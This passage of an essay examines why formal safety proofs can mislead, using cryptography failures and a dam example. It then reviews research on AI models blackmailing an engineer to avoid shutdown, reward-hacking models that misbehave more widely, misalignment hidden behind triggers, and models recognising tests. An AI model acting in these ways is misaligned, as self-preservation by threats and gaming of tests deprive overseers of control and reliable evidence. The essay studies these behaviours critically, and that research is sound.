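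Rabin's theorem was correct. The attack relies on the same fact as the proof, that anything able to decrypt messages, including the user's own machine, can be used to factor n. The flaw was in the definition of security, which left out an attacker who could ask for decryptions.

Later attackers found other omissions. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of RSA, a widely used encryption system, by studying the error messages from failed attempts. Others have worked out secrets from the electricity a computer uses. Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007 a group published a digital signature scheme with a four-page security proof, and two years later another group easily broke the scheme because the proof contained a mistake that nobody had spotted.

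Proofs that a program works correctly seem to fail less often than proofs that a cryptographic code is secure, and someone asked Wei Dai why proofs of Friendliness should resemble the second kind. Wei Dai answered that people can test an ordinary program, which weeds out false claims before anyone tries to prove them, and that correctness is easier to define than security. Wei Dai thought Friendliness was even harder to test and define than security.

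Machine checking has partly improved this situation since 2012. It would have caught the mistake in the four pages, but it would not have helped with Rivest's attack or Bleichenbacher's.

The same goes for Karnofsky's imaginary case, in which 100 experts had checked an argument for Friendliness and he still expected disaster with more than 90% probability. Lean could now do the experts' line-by-line checking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the proof had an 80% chance of being free of errors, and that everything else (the definition, the programmers' values, the AI's picture of the world) had a 12.5% chance of being right. A perfect machine check would then raise the overall chance of success from 10% to 12.5%, which wouldn't have changed Karnofsky's mind about switching the machine on. If he was wrong, he was wrong about how likely everything else was to be right.

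### A dam that never overflows

A theorem about safety can be true and still leave people in danger. In a simple example, a computer controls the gates of a dam, and its designers define "safe" to mean that the water is never above 100 metres when the computer takes its hourly reading. Rain and rivers add at most 2 metres an hour, and open gates let out 5 metres an hour. If the reading is above 98 metres, the computer opens the gates for the next hour. Otherwise it keeps them shut.

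Suppose the water starts at 100 metres or less. The designers can prove that the dam is always safe:

1. If a reading is 98 or less, the gates stay shut and the next reading is at most 98 + 2 = 100.
2. If a reading is between 98 and 100, the gates open and the next reading is at most 100 + 2 − 5 = 97.
3. So a safe reading always leads to another safe reading, and the first one was safe.

Lean would accept this at once. But whenever the gates open, 5 metres of the reservoir pour into a town below the dam. The theorem doesn't cover the town because the definition leaves it out.

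If someone notices that the rules omit the town, they can add one that limits the gates to releasing 1 metre an hour. The proof should then fail, and it does, because during a long storm the water rises by at least 1 metre an hour whatever the computer does. No program can protect both the dam and the town, so the designers need a different dam. The assumptions can also fail. If a storm adds 4 metres in an hour, a reading of 98 becomes 102.

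The dam has only two settings, so its designers had a fair chance of thinking of the town. A superintelligence could do a vast number of things, and its designers would have to think of everything those actions might damage. In the discussion of *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, a contributor makes this distinction between securing software against attack, which is feasible, and showing that the software threatens nothing else, which requires writing every possible harm into the proof.

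Omissions are also harder to notice in a definition of safety than in most mathematics. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. But if Axiom had defined one of the groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and the proof would presumably have failed. So the proof is good evidence that the definitions are right. In the dam example, leaving out the town made the theorem easier to prove, so a successful proof wouldn't reveal the omission.

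### What a proof is still good for

MIRI argued in 2013 that a proof can give people more confidence than they could otherwise have, though not certainty. It quoted a point Yudkowsky had made on a mailing list in 2005, that if the underlying logic is consistent, a formal proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, because the steps can't go wrong separately. In an informal argument, where they can, if each of ten thousand steps has a 99.99% chance of being right and the mistakes are independent, there is only a 37% chance that all of them are right.

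A machine-checked proof therefore narrows down where a critic has to look. If the dam fails, the fault must be in the definition of "safe", in the figures for rain and gates, in the claim that the real computer follows the rule, or in Lean. A critic can check these in an afternoon. The physicists on the Yang–Mills committee limited their search in the same way, and five people did in about two weeks what would otherwise have taken far longer. A mistake in *Creating Friendly AI*, by contrast, could be anywhere in its roughly 280 pages.

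MIRI's slogan was that "If we prove it correct, it might work", and if we don't, it definitely won't. The first claim is fair, but the second is too strong, because a method that nobody can prove correct may still happen to work. MIRI didn't expect anyone to verify a whole AI, and suggested that the proofs might cover only a top layer that controls the rest.

Smaller guarantees may be easier to achieve. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues for designing safety into AIs and into the physical and digital infrastructure around them, and suggests that researchers might be able to extract from neural networks a formal description they can reason about. "This chip runs only programs that its owner has signed" is much easier to define than "good for humanity". Other people could check a proof about the chip, though it wouldn't show that the AI was Friendly.

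### Training Claude not to blackmail

In *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, Gwern quotes a warning that the computer scientist Donald Knuth attached to some code: beware of bugs, because he had only proved it correct and hadn't tried it. Karnofsky had similar doubts about relying on an untested theory.

AI companies now run many experiments, and Anthropic's work on blackmail is a good example of what these can show. In 2025 its researchers put AI models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic then tried to train this behavior out of its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a report on the company's own research blog, describes the results.

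Anthropic considered two explanations for the bad behaviour. The later stages of training might have rewarded it by accident, or it might have come from the huge body of text a model learns from first, and later training might have failed to remove it. Anthropic came to favour the second.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of trials and that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored 0%. Anthropic changed many things between these models, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of any one training method.

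The comparisons between methods are more informative. Training a model on situations very like the test cut the blackmail rate significantly, but didn't improve its results on separate alignment tests that the researchers had kept out of the training. They also trained models on stories about AIs that behave admirably and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Although these stories and documents didn't resemble the tests, training on them cut bad behaviour by more than a factor of three. Even after that improvement, a model that had misbehaved 60% of the time might still do so nearly 20% of the time.

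Anthropic's own caveats are the most useful part for a sceptical reader. Training on artificial temptations brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate near zero, but the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from that training. Someone who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought these models about equally safe.

How much a score of 0% shows also depends on how many times the researchers ran the test. As a rule of thumb, if something never happens in N independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/N. After 1,000 clean trials, that is 0.3%. At that rate, a model faced with a million temptations in ordinary use would misbehave about 3,000 times, assuming those temptations resemble the ones in the test.

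### What outside testers can find

A referee could ask whether the comparisons in Anthropic's report were fair and whether the conclusions followed, but couldn't learn from the report what the model would do in situations it doesn't describe. Anyone with access to the model can test it in those situations.

Outside testing matters especially here because the blackmail story has been public since 2025. Later models may well have read about it and could have learned that it is a test. An outside tester can write a new story with a different company, threat and temptation, and keep it secret until the model has answered. Testers can also run a scenario far more often than the company did, or publish results that make the company look bad. A company that tries twenty versions of a test may be tempted to report only the flattering results, and a referee would never know about the rest.

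Testing the finished model can't establish that the method works, because the model may behave well for reasons that have nothing to do with stories about admirable AIs. To test the method, outsiders have to apply it to another model and compare the result with a copy that didn't get the training. No independent group seems to have done this yet with Anthropic's exact method.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a discouraging result for a related technique. It studies models that learn to cheat on their training tasks to earn reward. These models also began to misbehave in other ways, while models that never learned to cheat didn't. The experimenters tried two remedies. The first was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, and models trained this way behaved almost as well as those that had never cheated. The second was to train the model beforehand on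 artificial documents meant to convince it that cheating was compatible with being a good AI.

The documents changed what the model professed, and it kept to the new belief under direct questions, hostile prompts and debate. But the documents didn't stop the wider misbehaviour.

This means that nobody should judge such training by asking the model about its values. The training in *Shallow Beliefs* might have looked successful if the experimenters had stopped at the interviews. The result doesn't refute Anthropic, which used different documents for a different purpose and measured its models' behavior as well as their answers.

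Another paper, *Conditional misalignment* (2026), reports that common remedies can hide this kind of misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. A tester who never finds the trigger will see no misbehaviour. More testers with more varied scenarios are more likely to find it, provided they don't all copy their scenarios from the same published test.

### From today's models to a superintelligence

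Replicating a result shows that it wasn't a fluke or made up. If ten groups all find that Anthropic's method reduces blackmail, readers can be fairly sure that it does so in models like the ones tested. But the tenth group adds very little evidence about a superintelligence, because none of the ten tested one.

Repeating the experiment on stronger and stronger models helps more. If a method works less well with each new generation, that is probably a reliable early warning. If it keeps working, the result is harder to interpret. The blackmail rate could stay at zero because the training gave the models better values, or because more capable models are better at recognising a test. Both explanations predict the same score, so another zero doesn't help a reader choose between them. ARC's contest dealt with a similar problem, in which honest and dishonest reporters agreed in every case that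 people could check.

Researchers can try to separate the two explanations by using tests that a model cannot recognise as tests, or by examining its inner workings while it decides. Both methods become harder as models improve. The people running these experiments could switch off every model, but they might not be able to switch off a superintelligence, and nobody can safely reproduce that condition.

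Someone with an unpublished theory of alignment can use experiments to earn some trust. If the theory explains how training shapes a model's behaviour, it should predict something about the next model that other theories don't, such as which kind of training will fail and in what situations. If the author publishes the prediction in advance, strangers can test it without seeing the rest of the theory. Several correct predictions in a row would be a much better reason to read the full theory than endorsements from the author's friends.
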